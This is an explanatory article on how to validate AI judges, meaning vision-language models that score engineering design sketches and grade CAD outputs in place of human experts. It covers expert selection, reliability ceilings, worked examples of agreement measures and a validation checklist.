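# Replacing expert ratings with AI judges in engineering design: validation and equivalence testing

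## What AI judges are asked to do in engineering design

An AI judge is an AI model prompted to rate or compare designs in place of a human rater. In engineering design, it is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers use AI judges to score concept sketches, a task traditionally done by human experts, and to grade the computer-aided design (CAD) models, diagrams and written answers that other AI models produce. Whether a judge's scores can replace an expert's has to be tested empirically, and the answer depends on which quality is being rated and how the scores will be used.

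### Why people rate designs

In conceptual design, the earliest stage of product development, designers work out what customers need, generate many ideas and select a few to develop. Each concept is typically a hand-drawn sketch with some handwritten notes. It has no weight, strength or price to measure, so someone has to judge it by looking at the sketch. The selection matters because the early design stages determine 70 to 80% of a product's life-cycle costs, according to expert estimates cited by Picard, Edwards and colleagues (2023) in *From Concept to Manufacturing*.

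A criterion is the quality that a rater scores. Common criteria for sketches are creativity, uniqueness, usefulness and drawing quality. Formulas exist for some of these, but they can miss nuances that experts weigh, and many researchers prefer the Consensual Assessment Technique, which averages the scores of several experts for each design. A typical scale runs from 1 to 6 in whole numbers, for example from the least creative design to the most creative. It has no middle value for an undecided rater to pick. The scores rank the designs, but the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 5 to 6.

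Expert rating is slow because every expert has to look at every design, usually for several criteria. Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AI Judges in Design*. An expert who earns $200 an hour and needs 15 seconds per design would take a little over four hours to rate 1,000 designs for uniqueness, at a cost of $833. Adding a second expert and three more criteria would multiply that by eight, to about 33 hours and $6,700. They propose that the expert instead rate nine designs as examples and a model rate the other 991 at about $0.17 each, or $168 in all. They estimate that this would save 78% of the $833. (They put the nine examples at $12.50, but at 15 seconds per design the cost is $7.50, which barely changes the saving.) Their estimate omits the cost of checking the model's ratings, which requires expert ratings of many more than nine designs, so researchers save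 money only when they reuse a judge that they have already checked.

### Where the idea came from

The use of models as judges grew out of research on chatbots. A request such as "write a travel blog post about Hawaii" has no single correct answer, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes human evaluation as "exceptionally slow and costly". In that study, six chatbots answered 80 questions, and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, judged which of two answers was better. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, were given the same choice and cast around 3,000 votes.

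With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. The often-repeated figure of about 80% comes from these results. With ties counted, the two figures drop to 66% and 63%. Random voting would reach 50% without ties and 33% with them. GPT-4's agreement with human voters rose from about 70% when the chatbots being compared were evenly matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal in quality.

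Zheng and colleagues described three forms of judging that are still in use: comparing two answers, scoring a single answer, and grading an answer against a reference solution. The reference can make a large difference. In 20 trials on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times with the ordinary prompt and 3 times when the prompt included a solution it had already worked out independently.

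Other groups soon trained models specifically for judging, and *JudgeBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark for testing the judges. *FairJudge* (2026) described the approach as a "practical paradigm" for evaluating models. This work doesn't automatically transfer to design, because the 2023 result concerns which of two texts people prefer, whereas a design judge often has to look at a drawing and give it a numerical score.

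Vision-language models (VLMs) made that step possible. Most combine a language model with a vision encoder, which converts an image into numerical tokens that the language model processes alongside the words. To use a VLM as a judge, a researcher writes a prompt that contains the design task, the criterion, the scale and the design. The prompt may also include a few other designs with an expert's ratings, so that the model can imitate the expert's ratings. This technique is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model.

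### Rating designs that people made

The central example of AI judging in engineering design is the sketch-rating study by Edwards and colleagues, first posted in April 2025. It compares five AI judges with human experts on sketches of milk frothers and smartphone holders.

In an earlier, simpler trial, Picard and colleagues asked GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 VLM, to judge which of two milk-frother sketches was more similar to a third. Eleven people had done the same task in a previous study. Ten sketches make 360 such triplets, and a hundred would make 485,100, which is one reason to want a machine for the task. GPT-4V produced five logical contradictions, as did the best of the eleven people. In a contradiction, A is judged closer to B than to C, B closer to C than to A, and C closer to A than to B. On 50 repeated triplets, GPT-4V gave the same answer 94% of the time, against an average of 63%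 for the people.

However, Picard and colleagues note that a naive model could be consistent without understanding a sketch. They drew a map of the ten designs from GPT-4V's answers, with similar designs close together, and compared it with a map drawn from the pooled answers of eleven people. Both maps had one group of three designs that show cups of milk and another of two that use bicycles, and in both a countertop jet turbine stood out as the most unusual idea. This is encouraging, but the comparison was made by eye and covered only ten designs.

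GPT-4V did much worse at a more ordinary rating task. The researchers showed it seven syringe concepts and asked for a Pugh chart, a table that marks each concept as better than, equal to or worse than a reference concept on each criterion. GPT-4V laid out the table correctly but filled it only with hypothetical values. Its stated reason was that it had too little information about the concepts.

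### Grading what other models produce

The demand for AI judges here comes from benchmarks, because someone has to grade the CAD scripts and answers to engineering questions that models now produce. Most of the work by Picard and colleagues, whose journal version appeared in 2025, is a benchmark of this kind. It has more than 1,000 queries and covers conceptual design, detailed design, manufacturing and inspection, and textbook problems, with some tests of spatial reasoning added. The researchers tested GPT-4V and an open-source vision-language model, LLaVA 1.6 34B, and set the grading rules.

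The CAD task illustrates the labour involved. The model received an engineering drawing of a block with a blind hole (one that stops before the far side). It had to describe the part (1 point), extract and name five dimensions (10 points), and write a script that builds the part (6 points). The script earned one point for running without errors and one for each of five features it got right: the block's dimensions, the face with the hole, and the hole's centring, depth and diameter. It lost a point for every superfluous feature. If the part was wrong, the researchers sent the model four views of it and scored the next attempt, up to five attempts in total. They ran the procedure nine times, and only one first attempt was correct.

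Even a strict rule left room for judgement. The description "rectangular block with a cylindrical hole or recess in it" earned its point although, as Picard and colleagues remark, it does not show whether GPT-4V had recognised the hole as blind. Grading textbook answers also took judgement, because a free-text answer counted as correct if its meaning was similar to the model solution, and a calculation needed both the right number and reasonable steps leading to it.

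Picard and colleagues do not state what share of the grading they did by hand. The points on offer allow a rough estimate.

| What scoring requires | Tasks | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a choice from a fixed list against a key | Matching sketches to descriptions, concrete defects, spatial tests | 585 |
| Finding a known answer in a reply or script | Topology optimisation (computed material layouts), 3D-printing rules, machining features | 240 |
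| Reading an explanation or inspecting a part | Engineering drawings, CAD scripts, textbook problems | 288 |

By this grouping, about a quarter of the 1,113 points required a reader's judgement, and nearly half required a person or program to interpret more than a multiple-choice answer. The share of marking time was probably larger, since inspecting a CAD model takes longer than checking a letter against a key. The published totals are 540 points for GPT-4V and 326 for LLaVA, which could not attempt the tasks with several images. GPT-4V's total omits a score of −22 on 3D printing, which would reduce it to 518. Both models are long out of date, but newer models' answers to such questions still have to be marked.

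The 3D-printing task also used GPT-4V as a judge. The researchers prepared ten parts that each broke one printing rule and ten that broke none, and they printed the second ten to check that they could be printed. GPT-4V predicted failure in all 60 queries over three rounds, so it was right half the time but never distinguished good parts from bad ones.

Researchers can avoid hand grading by writing questions that a program can score. *DesignQA*, by Doris, Grandi and colleagues, does this with 1,449 questions on the 140-page rule book of Formula SAE, a student racing-car competition. Its program scores yes-or-no answers for accuracy and quoted rules by the words they share with the original. Explanations are harder to score. Doris and colleagues used three automatic measures of similarity to a human-written explanation, and acknowledge that the task has "no perfect solution". Counting shared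 words, for example, would rate "the frame complies with the rule" and "the frame hardly complies with the rule" as nearly identical, although the second means almost the opposite. An AI judge is attractive because it can, in principle, take the meaning of an explanation into account.

This job has correct answers that do not depend on expert opinion, which is the only standard available for rating a sketch's creativity. A hole is either blind or not, so a judge that gets this wrong is wrong even if an expert made the same mistake.

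### Three meanings of "replace"

A claim that an AI judge can replace experts may mean that it can replace one expert on a panel, replace the whole panel, or sort the designs before the experts see them. Each use needs different evidence. Suppose three experts rate six designs and, unlike real experts, agree on every score. Three imaginary AI judges rate the same designs.

| | Experts | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z |
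|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Design B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Design C | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Design D | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Design E | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Design F | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Average score | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Average gap from the experts | – | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Top two designs | A, B | F, E | A, B | A, C |

If an AI judge replaces one of the three experts on a panel, its average score should match the experts' average, but that alone is not sufficient. Judge Y would lower every panel score by two thirds of a point, so designs rated by this panel would look worse than designs rated by an all-human one. Judge X would leave the overall average at 4.0, and averaging its scores with those of the two remaining experts would reduce its errors enough that A and B still ranked highest. It would still be a poor replacement, because its scores for individual designs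 are often far from the experts' scores.

If the AI judge replaces the whole panel, no human ratings remain to dilute its errors, so its scores have to match the experts' on each design. Judge X fails this test completely despite its perfect average, and only Judge Z comes close.

Judge Y is the best choice for sorting designs when the experts will review only the two most promising, even though all its scores are two points too low. Judge Z is the most accurate of the three, but it would have discarded design B.

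Real raters show the same pattern. Edwards and colleagues report on a trained novice, a non-expert who had learned to rate from examples that experts selected. The novice's scores for drawing quality were close to one expert's on average but ranked the designs differently. Edwards and colleagues conclude that the workflow determines which statistical tests matter.

A validation therefore begins with the judge's intended use. The next step is to choose the experts, the designs and the judge's prompt, and to measure how closely the experts agree with each other, since the judge can hardly be held to a stricter standard. Researchers then measure how closely the judge agrees with the experts on each design and test whether the average ratings are equivalent. If the judge will join a panel, they also test whether it can replace a member. These results have to be read together because they can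 conflict, as they do in the sketch-rating study. CAD models, structures and diagrams need their own checks, because a judge can be wrong about facts there. It is also worth looking for systematic errors that don't show up in the averages before deciding how far to rely on the judge.

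## Preparing the comparison: experts, designs and judge

How well an AI judge appears to match experts depends partly on which experts and designs researchers choose beforehand, how they word the prompt and which examples they include in it. Some of these choices make the test harder for the judge and others make it easier, often unintentionally.

### Who counts as an expert

Design has no agreed definition of an expert. *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2013) used a strict one in a study where people rated the creativity of mousetraps. Its experts had an engineering degree, at least ten years of professional experience and membership of the professional body Engineers Australia. Fifteen such engineers took part, along with 31 first-year engineering students, whom the researchers called quasi-experts, and 274 students from a psychology class.

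The engineering students were poor substitutes for engineers when rating creativity. Their average ratings correlated at 0.96 with those of the psychology students but at only 0.52 with those of the engineers. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) Both student groups agreed much more closely with the engineers on whether a trap would work, with correlations of almost 0.8. These figures are rough because there were only five mousetraps. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.52 is about −0.7 to 0.96. The study suggests that expertise can matter, but it is weak evidence of how much.

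The two experts who rated the milk-frother sketches, by contrast, were specialists in judging ideas. Miller, Hunter and colleagues (2021) report in *How Should We Measure Creativity in Engineering Design?* that one had graduate degrees and the other had completed graduate coursework, both in a field related to engineering design. Each had at least four years of applied experience and had published at least six papers on design and creativity assessment. A model that matched them would therefore be rating like a design researcher. A product engineer at an appliance company might rate the same sketches differently.

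### The Consensual Assessment Technique

The Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, treats a product as creative to the extent that suitable experts independently agree that it is. In *Consensual Assessment*, Buelin and Denson (2019) recommend the technique for teaching engineering graphics and list three conditions: the raters must know the field, they must not have conferred with one another, and the researcher must not have trained them. Raters normally receive no definition of creativity. Kaufman and colleagues instructed people rating short stories to compare the stories with one another, use the full scale and rely on their own sense of what is creative.

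Since the technique has no outside standard, the agreement between experts is the main evidence that their scores mean anything. Researchers usually measure it with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which runs from 0 for no reliability to 1 for perfect reliability, and they usually want at least 0.7. That floor applies to the average of the whole panel. The scores of a single expert can be much less reliable, because averaging cancels out some of the individual quirks. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the relationship:

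R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one expert's scores, k is the number of experts and R is the reliability of their average. If r is 0.54, two experts are just enough to bring R to the floor of 0.7. If r is 0.24, two experts bring R to only 0.39, and it takes eight to pass 0.7. Panels of about ten are common in creativity research, but the milk-frother sketches were rated by two experts.

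A large panel can also be reliable and wrong. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), 10 experts and 106 non-experts rated 205 poems. The non-experts' average had a reliability of 0.94, higher than the experts' 0.83, but the two averages correlated at only 0.22. Having so many raters made the non-experts' average very stable, but it measured something other than what the experts meant by creativity, and an AI judge's ratings can have the same problem.

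### What trained novices can do

Before AI judges, researchers usually saved experts' time by training novices to rate designs. Miller and colleagues tested this approach on more than 900 milk-frother sketches. Their three novices were psychology undergraduates who had each coded creativity in at least three earlier projects. Experts and novices trained for about 20 hours, discussing rating biases, practising on sample ideas and explaining their ratings. They then rated the sketches independently over a month.

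| | Reliability of the two experts' average | Reliability of the three novices' average | Correlation between the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Quality | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Overall creativity | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

Miller and colleagues concluded that trained novices can replace experts for rating novelty but not quality. They advised against asking for a single creativity score unless researchers validate it first, because even the experts fell far below 0.7. The two groups also seem to have meant different things by "creativity". According to the paper's text, experts' creativity scores depended more on quality and novices' more on novelty, but a table swaps the two labels. It is therefore unclear which group favored which, though their priorities were opposite either way.

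The word "novelty" is ambiguous too. Miller and colleagues also scored the sketches with a widely used formula that treats a design as novel if its features are rare in the set. These scores correlated at −0.11 with the experts' novelty ratings, so the formula and the experts were measuring different things. A researcher who writes "novelty" in a prompt therefore has to check that the model and the experts use the same definition.

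Training the experts departs from the Consensual Assessment Technique as Amabile designed it. The training probably brought their scores closer together. If it did, an AI judge tested against them must meet a somewhat higher standard than one tested against untrained experts.

### Keeping the ratings independent

The judge and the experts have to rate without seeing each other's scores. If an expert who would have given a sketch 3 learns that the judge gave it 5 and settles on 4, the gap between them shrinks from two points to one although the judge has not improved. The simplest safeguard is to collect all the expert ratings before running the judge. This was already the case in the sketch-rating study by Edwards and colleagues, because its expert ratings came from earlier research.

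The judge must not see the experts' scores for the test designs either, so any design that appears in the prompt with its rating has to leave the test set. Similar designs are harder to deal with, because an example's rating can suggest the score of a test design that resembles it. In the milk-frother research, 141 students drew more than 900 sketches, an average of between six and seven each, and one student's sketches may be variations on the same idea. Researchers can avoid this problem by using all of a student's sketches as examples or all of them as test designs.

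Published ratings are also a problem because they may be in a model's training data, and both datasets in the study are on a public website. Memorised ratings are unlikely to explain the results, since the judge without examples rated creativity almost two points too high. Testing the judge on newly drawn sketches with unpublished ratings would show whether they do.

Even with perfect blinding, experts can draw on many more designs than the AI judge when they rate a sketch. An expert who has rated hundreds of milk frothers knows which ideas are common, while the judge receives only the new sketch and at most nine others. This puts the judge at a disadvantage, particularly in rating uniqueness, which depends on how a design compares with the rest of the set.

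### The two sets of sketches

The larger dataset has 934 sketches from engineering students, who had 20 minutes to draw ideas for a product that froths milk quickly. Two experts and three trained novices rated every sketch from 1 to 6 for uniqueness, creativity, usefulness and drawing quality. Miller and colleagues almost certainly analysed the same ratings, calling uniqueness "novelty" and usefulness "quality". Both papers trace the ratings to the same earlier research, and the reliabilities match closely after conversion with the Spearman–Brown formula, although Miller and colleagues describe a seven-point scale.

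The smaller dataset has 143 sketches by students, who had to design a fully 3D-printable smartphone holder for hands-free viewing. Three experts, and no novices, rated the sketches for uniqueness and for technical goodness, meaning how well a design suits the capabilities and limits of 3D printing.

The expert baseline is how closely two experts agree on the same designs. The table gives it in three forms. The rank correlation compares only how the experts ordered the designs, and the average gap is in points on the six-point scale. The last column applies the Spearman–Brown formula to the ICC.

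| | Rank correlation | Average gap | ICC of one expert's scores | Experts needed for a reliability of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk frothers: usefulness | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Milk frothers: uniqueness | 0.54 | 1.10 | 0.54 | 2 |
| Milk frothers: drawing quality | 0.37 | 1.16 | 0.33 | 5 |
| Milk frothers: creativity | 0.21 | 1.26 | 0.24 | 8 |
| Phone holders: uniqueness | 0.57 | 1.12 | 0.43 | 4 |

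The first three rows come from the 2025 conference version, in which Edwards and colleagues reported figures for all four milk-frother criteria. The other two rows come from the journal version. The average gap was probably smaller for technical goodness, because the gaps across both datasets ranged from 0.76 to 1.27 and no criterion in the table has a gap as low as 0.76.

The two experts agreed unusually little on creativity. Their rankings of the sketches were only loosely similar, with a rank correlation of 0.21, and their scores for a sketch differed by 1.25 points on average. A study that relied only on these two experts would have a weak standard for creativity but a fairly good one for usefulness.

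### The reliability ceiling

When experts disagree, even a perfect judge cannot agree closely with them. To see how closely it could, suppose that each expert's score for a design has two parts. One is a shared part, which both experts see in the design. The other is a private part, which comes from personal taste, mood and slips. Suppose also that the private parts are unrelated to each other and to the shared part, and that they vary equally for both experts. Let s be the variance of the shared part across designs and p the variance of the private part. The experts' scores have only the shared part in common, so the correlation between them is

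r = s / (s + p)

Now imagine a judge whose score is exactly the shared part. Its covariance with either expert is s. Its standard deviation is √s and the expert's is √(s + p), so its correlation with the expert is

s / (√s × √(s + p)) = √(s / (s + p)) = √r

For creativity, r is 0.21, so a judge that captured everything the two experts share would correlate with each of them at only about 0.46, the square root of r. This ceiling is about 0.61 for drawing quality, 0.73 for the uniqueness of milk frothers and 0.76 for usefulness.

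The same reasoning shows why beating the expert baseline is easier than it sounds. The baseline compares one noisy rater with another, so a judge that is as noisy as an expert will match it. In the model above, a judge whose scores correlate at c with the shared part will correlate at c × √r with an expert, which equals the baseline r when c equals √r. For creativity, a judge can therefore agree with an expert as well as another expert does while correlating at only 0.46 with the shared part and explaining 21% of its variance.

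In one run, the judge that used OpenAI's o3 model reached a rank correlation of 0.26 with Expert 2 on creativity, which is above the expert baseline but far below the ceiling. This means the judge agreed with Expert 2 slightly more than Expert 1 did, but it does not show that the judge rated creativity better than an expert.

The ceiling is an estimate that depends on the assumptions. The derivation applies to ordinary correlations and only approximately to rank correlations. If one expert is more consistent than the other, the two have different ceilings, whose product is r. For example, a baseline of 0.21 could come from ceilings of 0.7 and 0.3. A judge could also exceed the ceiling by learning one expert's personal taste from the examples.

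More experts would help, because averaging reduces the effect of each expert's individual quirks. Starting from a correlation of 0.21, the average of eight experts would have a reliability of 0.68, and a perfect judge could correlate with it at 0.82. Edwards and colleagues compared each judge with each expert separately, partly because an average of 3.5 is a score that neither expert gave and that a judge restricted to whole numbers cannot give. They also wanted figures they could compare directly with the agreement between experts. This is reasonable with two experts, but researchers with a larger panel could report comparisons with both the individual experts and the panel's average.

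### Building the five judges

The study's five judges differ in the model and in what the prompt contains besides the task, the criterion and the scale.

| Judge | Model | Rated examples | Material on the new sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | GPT-4o | None | Image |
| Text | GPT-4o | Nine, as text | Text |
| Text and image | GPT-4o | Nine, as text | Text and image |
| o1 | o1 | Nine, as text | Text and image |
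| o3 | o3 | Nine, as text | Text and image |

All three models are from OpenAI. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. The text is the student's handwritten description, which GPT-4o transcribed once for each sketch. Edwards and colleagues automated the transcription because typing in the notes by hand would reduce the labour saved by using an AI judge.

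The last three judges have the same inputs, so any difference between them comes from the model. It is harder to tell what the examples contribute. The text judge has nine examples that the first judge lacks, but it doesn't have the image. The text-and-image judge has the image and the examples, but it also has the transcribed description, which the first judge lacks. Comparing the text-and-image judge with a sixth judge that had the image and the description but no examples would have isolated the examples' effect.

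Edwards and colleagues settled the rest of the prompt in a pilot with 50 designs. The model had to describe the design and justify a rating before giving the number. They tried 1, 5, 7, 9, 15 and 20 examples, and nine worked best. Including an image of the new sketch improved the ratings, but including images of the examples did not, so they left those out. They call these experiments small-scale and do not identify the 50 designs. If some were also test designs, the prompt was partly tuned to the test, though 50 designs out of about 900 could not have had much influence.

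The nine examples had to be designs to which both experts had given the same score, with scores spread evenly from 1 to 6. An even spread shows the judge what a design at each score looks like, but not how often the experts use each score, which may be one reason why a judge's average can differ from theirs.

The researchers ran each judge three times, with newly drawn examples for each run and each criterion. When rating the uniqueness of phone holders, the o1 judge passed eight of the study's nine statistical tests against Expert 2 in the first run, four in the second and one in the third, so a single run could have made it look excellent or useless. The three runs don't show how the judge would do with other experts or other products, because the experts and nearly all the test designs were the same each time.

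Using an AI judge saves an estimated $652 per 1,000 designs, based on 12 trials with o1, but that saving first has to cover the cost of validation. At the same expert wage, having two experts rate 875 test designs on one criterion costs about $1,460, and running the judge once adds $150. Using the judge instead of one expert then saves about 66 cents per design, so researchers would break even after it had rated about 2,400 more designs on that criterion. With 200 test designs, they would break even after about 550.

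### How selection moves the bar

On most measures, Edwards and colleagues count a judge as close enough to an expert if it comes within 20% of the expert baseline. Anything that weakens the baseline therefore makes the test easier to pass.

In the milk-frother dataset, the researchers set aside 50 sketches on which the experts' scores matched, drew the examples from these and tested the judges on the rest. About 875 remained after they also dropped sketches with missing ratings. Excluding the 50 sketches makes the experts look less consistent than they were. For uniqueness, the average gap between the experts' scores on the test designs was 1.10 points. If the 50 sketches all had matching uniqueness scores, including them would reduce this gap to about 1.04 and lower the largest gap a judge could have and still pass from 1.32 to 1.25. The judge would probably have done well on some of those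 sketches too, but it is unlikely to have matched the experts on all 50, so excluding them made the test slightly easier to pass.

Drawing examples from designs the experts agreed on also makes the judge less likely to pick up one expert's personal taste, because it learns from scores that reflect what the experts share. That is sensible if the judge is meant to represent experts in general, but it means the examples never show how an expert handles a contested design.

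For the phone holders, the researchers had three experts and used the pair with the highest raw agreement as the baseline. This should make the test harder for the AI judge, because it is compared with the most consistent experts available. On uniqueness, however, the choice seems to have made the test easier, based on the published weighted kappa values, which measure agreement corrected for chance.

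| Pair of experts | Weighted kappa for uniqueness |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (the baseline) | 0.42 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.36 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.66 |

The baseline pair may have agreed best across both criteria together, or had the most identical scores, but on this measure it falls below the three pairs' average of 0.48. With a baseline of 0.42, a judge needs a kappa of 0.34 to pass, and in the first run all five judges reached that against Expert 2. With Experts 2 and 3 as the baseline, the threshold would have been 0.53, and only the o3 judge would have passed.

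Picking the best judge after the test also overstates how well it would do on new designs, because even among five judges of equal ability, one will score highest by luck. Reporting the "top AI judge" for each criterion has this weakness. Researchers can avoid it by using a separate set of designs to choose one judge, then testing only that one.

### A checklist before the first score

- State who the experts are and why they qualify. Have them all rate a small batch of designs first, and use the Spearman–Brown formula to work out how many experts the full study needs.
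- Give the experts and the judge the same definition of each criterion, and collect the expert ratings before anyone sees a score from the judge.
- Divide the designs into a tuning set and a test set, with all of one designer's work on the same side. Choose the prompt, the examples and the judge on the tuning set, and use the test set once.
- Fix the exact model version and save the full prompt, the settings and every answer. "GPT-4o" is not precise enough, whereas the release that Edwards and colleagues used, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is. A newer model is a new judge and needs its own test.
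- Decide how many runs to make, and report the spread between them as well as the average.
- Compute the expert baseline for every pair of experts, and once more with the example designs put back.
- Write down the intended use, the agreement measures and the margins before looking at the test scores. Edwards and colleagues justified their margin of one point by how far the experts differed in the same data. Taking it from earlier data, or from the smallest difference that would change a design decision, removes any suspicion that the result influenced the margin.

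## Measuring agreement design by design

An agreement measure quantifies how close two raters' scores are, design by design. No single measure is enough, because each is sensitive to only some kinds of disagreement, so the same judge can do very well on one measure and very badly on another.

### Ten invented designs

Suppose an expert and three judges rate ten designs from 1 to 6. The high judge always gives one point more than the expert. The constant judge gives every design a 4. The noisy judge matches the expert on average, but each of its scores is one point too high or too low.

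| Design | Expert | High judge | Constant rater | Noisy judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| F | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| H | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| I | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| J | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The usual measures give these results:

| Measure | High judge | Constant rater | Noisy judge |
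|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Mean difference (expert minus judge) | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Limits of agreement | −1.0 to −1.0 | −2.2 to 1.8 | −2.1 to 2.1 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1.00 | undefined | 0.71 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Overlap of the top three | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The constant rater has the smallest error, although it gives every design the same score. The high judge has the best rank correlation and top-three overlap, and the noisy judge is slightly ahead on kappa and the intraclass correlation.

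### Distance between the scores

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between two raters' scores, whatever its direction:

MAE = Σ |expert − judge| / n

Here n is the number of designs. The MAE is in points on the rating scale, which makes it easy to understand. It doesn't show whether the errors all go the same way. The high judge and the noisy judge both have an MAE of 1.0, but subtracting one point from every score would remove the high judge's error and leave the noisy judge's MAE at 1.0.

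Bland–Altman analysis keeps the direction. It starts from the difference between the two scores for each design and reports the average of these differences, b, with limits of agreement around it:

limits = b ± 1.96 × SD

SD is the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences are roughly normal, about 95% of them lie within the limits of agreement. The mean difference shows whether the AI judge scores higher than the expert on average, and the limits show how far a single score may be from the expert's. An equivalence test is needed to decide whether the mean difference is small enough to ignore.

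An AI judge can have the same mean rating as the experts and still disagree with them on every design. In the earlier example of six designs, Judge X matched the experts' average exactly but gave its highest score to one of the designs they rated lowest.

The limits can also be so wide that a judge could stay within them and still be of little use. Edwards and colleagues found a mean difference of 0.20 between the two experts' creativity ratings of milk frothers, with limits 3.16 points either side, or from about −3.0 to 3.4. Two scores on that scale can differ by at most 5 points.

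Plotting each difference against the average of the two scores helps distinguish the constant rater from the noisy judge. Their limits of agreement are similar, but the constant rater's points fall on a straight rising line because it overrates every weak design and underrates every strong one.

### Order

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, replaces each rater's scores with ranks and then computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks:

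ρ = covariance of the ranks / (SD of the expert's ranks × SD of the judge's ranks)

Designs with the same score each get the average of the ranks they occupy. For example, the expert's three 5s occupy the top three places, so each gets the middle rank. A ρ of 1 means the two raters order the designs identically, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

ρ depends only on the order of the ratings, so a judge's generosity doesn't affect it. The high judge scores a perfect 1.00 and would still do so if its ratings were two points too high. ρ is undefined for the constant rater, because its ranks don't vary and the formula divides by zero. Software may return a blank or an error, and a researcher who drops such cases from an average removes the worst judges from the results.

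### Agreement corrected for chance

Quadratic weighted kappa compares the judge's squared errors with those it would make if its scores had no connection to the designs:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The chance figure is the average squared difference over all possible pairs of an expert score and a judge score, whether or not they are for the same design. For the high judge, the average squared difference is 1.00 on the real pairs and 2.92 on all possible pairs, so κ is 1 − 1.00/2.92, or 0.66. Squaring makes a two-point error count four times as much as a one-point error. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The constant rater gives every design the same score, so its average squared difference is the same on both sets of pairs and its κ is always exactly 0.

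The chance figure also equals the sum of the variance of the expert's scores, the variance of the judge's scores, and the square of the mean difference. Readers can use this form to work out from published tables how widely each rater's scores were spread.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) gets to almost the same place by dividing up the variation in the scores. For two raters, the version for absolute agreement is

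ICC = (D − E) / (D + E + 2 × (R − E) / n)

An analysis of variance gives D, the mean square between designs, R, the mean square between the two raters, and E, the mean square for what is left over. For the noisy judge, D is 3.13, E is 0.56 and R is 0, so the ICC is 0.72. Another version of the ICC, which measures consistency and leaves out the term with R, would give the high judge a perfect 1.00, so a paper that reports an ICC has to specify which version it used.

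With many designs, this ICC and quadratic weighted kappa are practically the same number. In the creativity results of Edwards and colleagues, they never differ by more than 0.01. A judge that passes on one will nearly always pass on the other, and counting both counts the same evidence twice. (Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to larger panels and missing scores.)

Both measures combine bias and random error, which matter differently in practice. The high judge and the noisy judge have nearly the same κ, although the high judge has a simple bias and the noisy judge makes random errors. Finding the cause of a low κ therefore requires checking the mean difference and ρ.

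Kappa, the ICC and ρ also depend on how varied the designs are. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains that the same measurement error looks larger when the rated items differ little from one another. In the earlier formula, r = s / (s + p), two raters correlate at 0.5 if the shared variance s and the private variance p are both 1. If removing the weak sketches beforehand lowers s to 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.2, although the raters are as careful as before. Researchers should therefore compare a judge's κ only with an expert baseline from the same designs.

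In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), people and models rated whether two database entries described the same thing. The correlation between human and model scores was 0.23 to 0.41 for matching pairs, compared with 0.78 to 0.87 for the other pairs. People gave all the matching pairs high scores, so those scores varied little. According to the study, this alone could lower the correlation.

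### Overlap of the top designs

When only the best designs go forward, the question is whether judge and expert would pick the same ones. Jaccard similarity is the number of designs in both top sets divided by the number in either:

J = (designs in both sets) / (designs in at least one set)

In the invented example, the expert's top three are A, B and C, and the noisy judge's are A, B and D. Two designs are in both sets and four are in at least one, so J is 0.50.

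Designs usually tie at the cutoff for a top set because the scale has only six points. Edwards and colleagues include every design tied at the cutoff in the expert's set. They then take at least as many of the judge's top-rated designs, again including all ties. Under this rule, the constant rater's top three includes all ten designs because they all tie, so J is 3/10. Edwards and colleagues repeat the calculation for the top 5%, 10%, 15% and so on, plot J against the size of the expert's set, and report the area under the curve (AUC).

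Jaccard similarity is meant to exclude everything below the cut, but it is less suitable for a shortlist that is deliberately longer than the expert's own selection. If a judge shortlists 20% of the designs, including all of the expert's top 5%, the shortlist is successful, but J is only 0.25. The share of the expert's favourites that reach the shortlist is a better measure in that case.

### The constant rater as a control

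No one would use a judge that always answers 4, as in the invented example, but it is a useful control. If it does well on a measure, then a good result on that measure can't by itself show that a judge has skill. Researchers in machine translation use a similar check. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes "sentinel" metrics, which are given only part of the information and which a sound evaluation should therefore rank low. One of them scores a translation without access to it.

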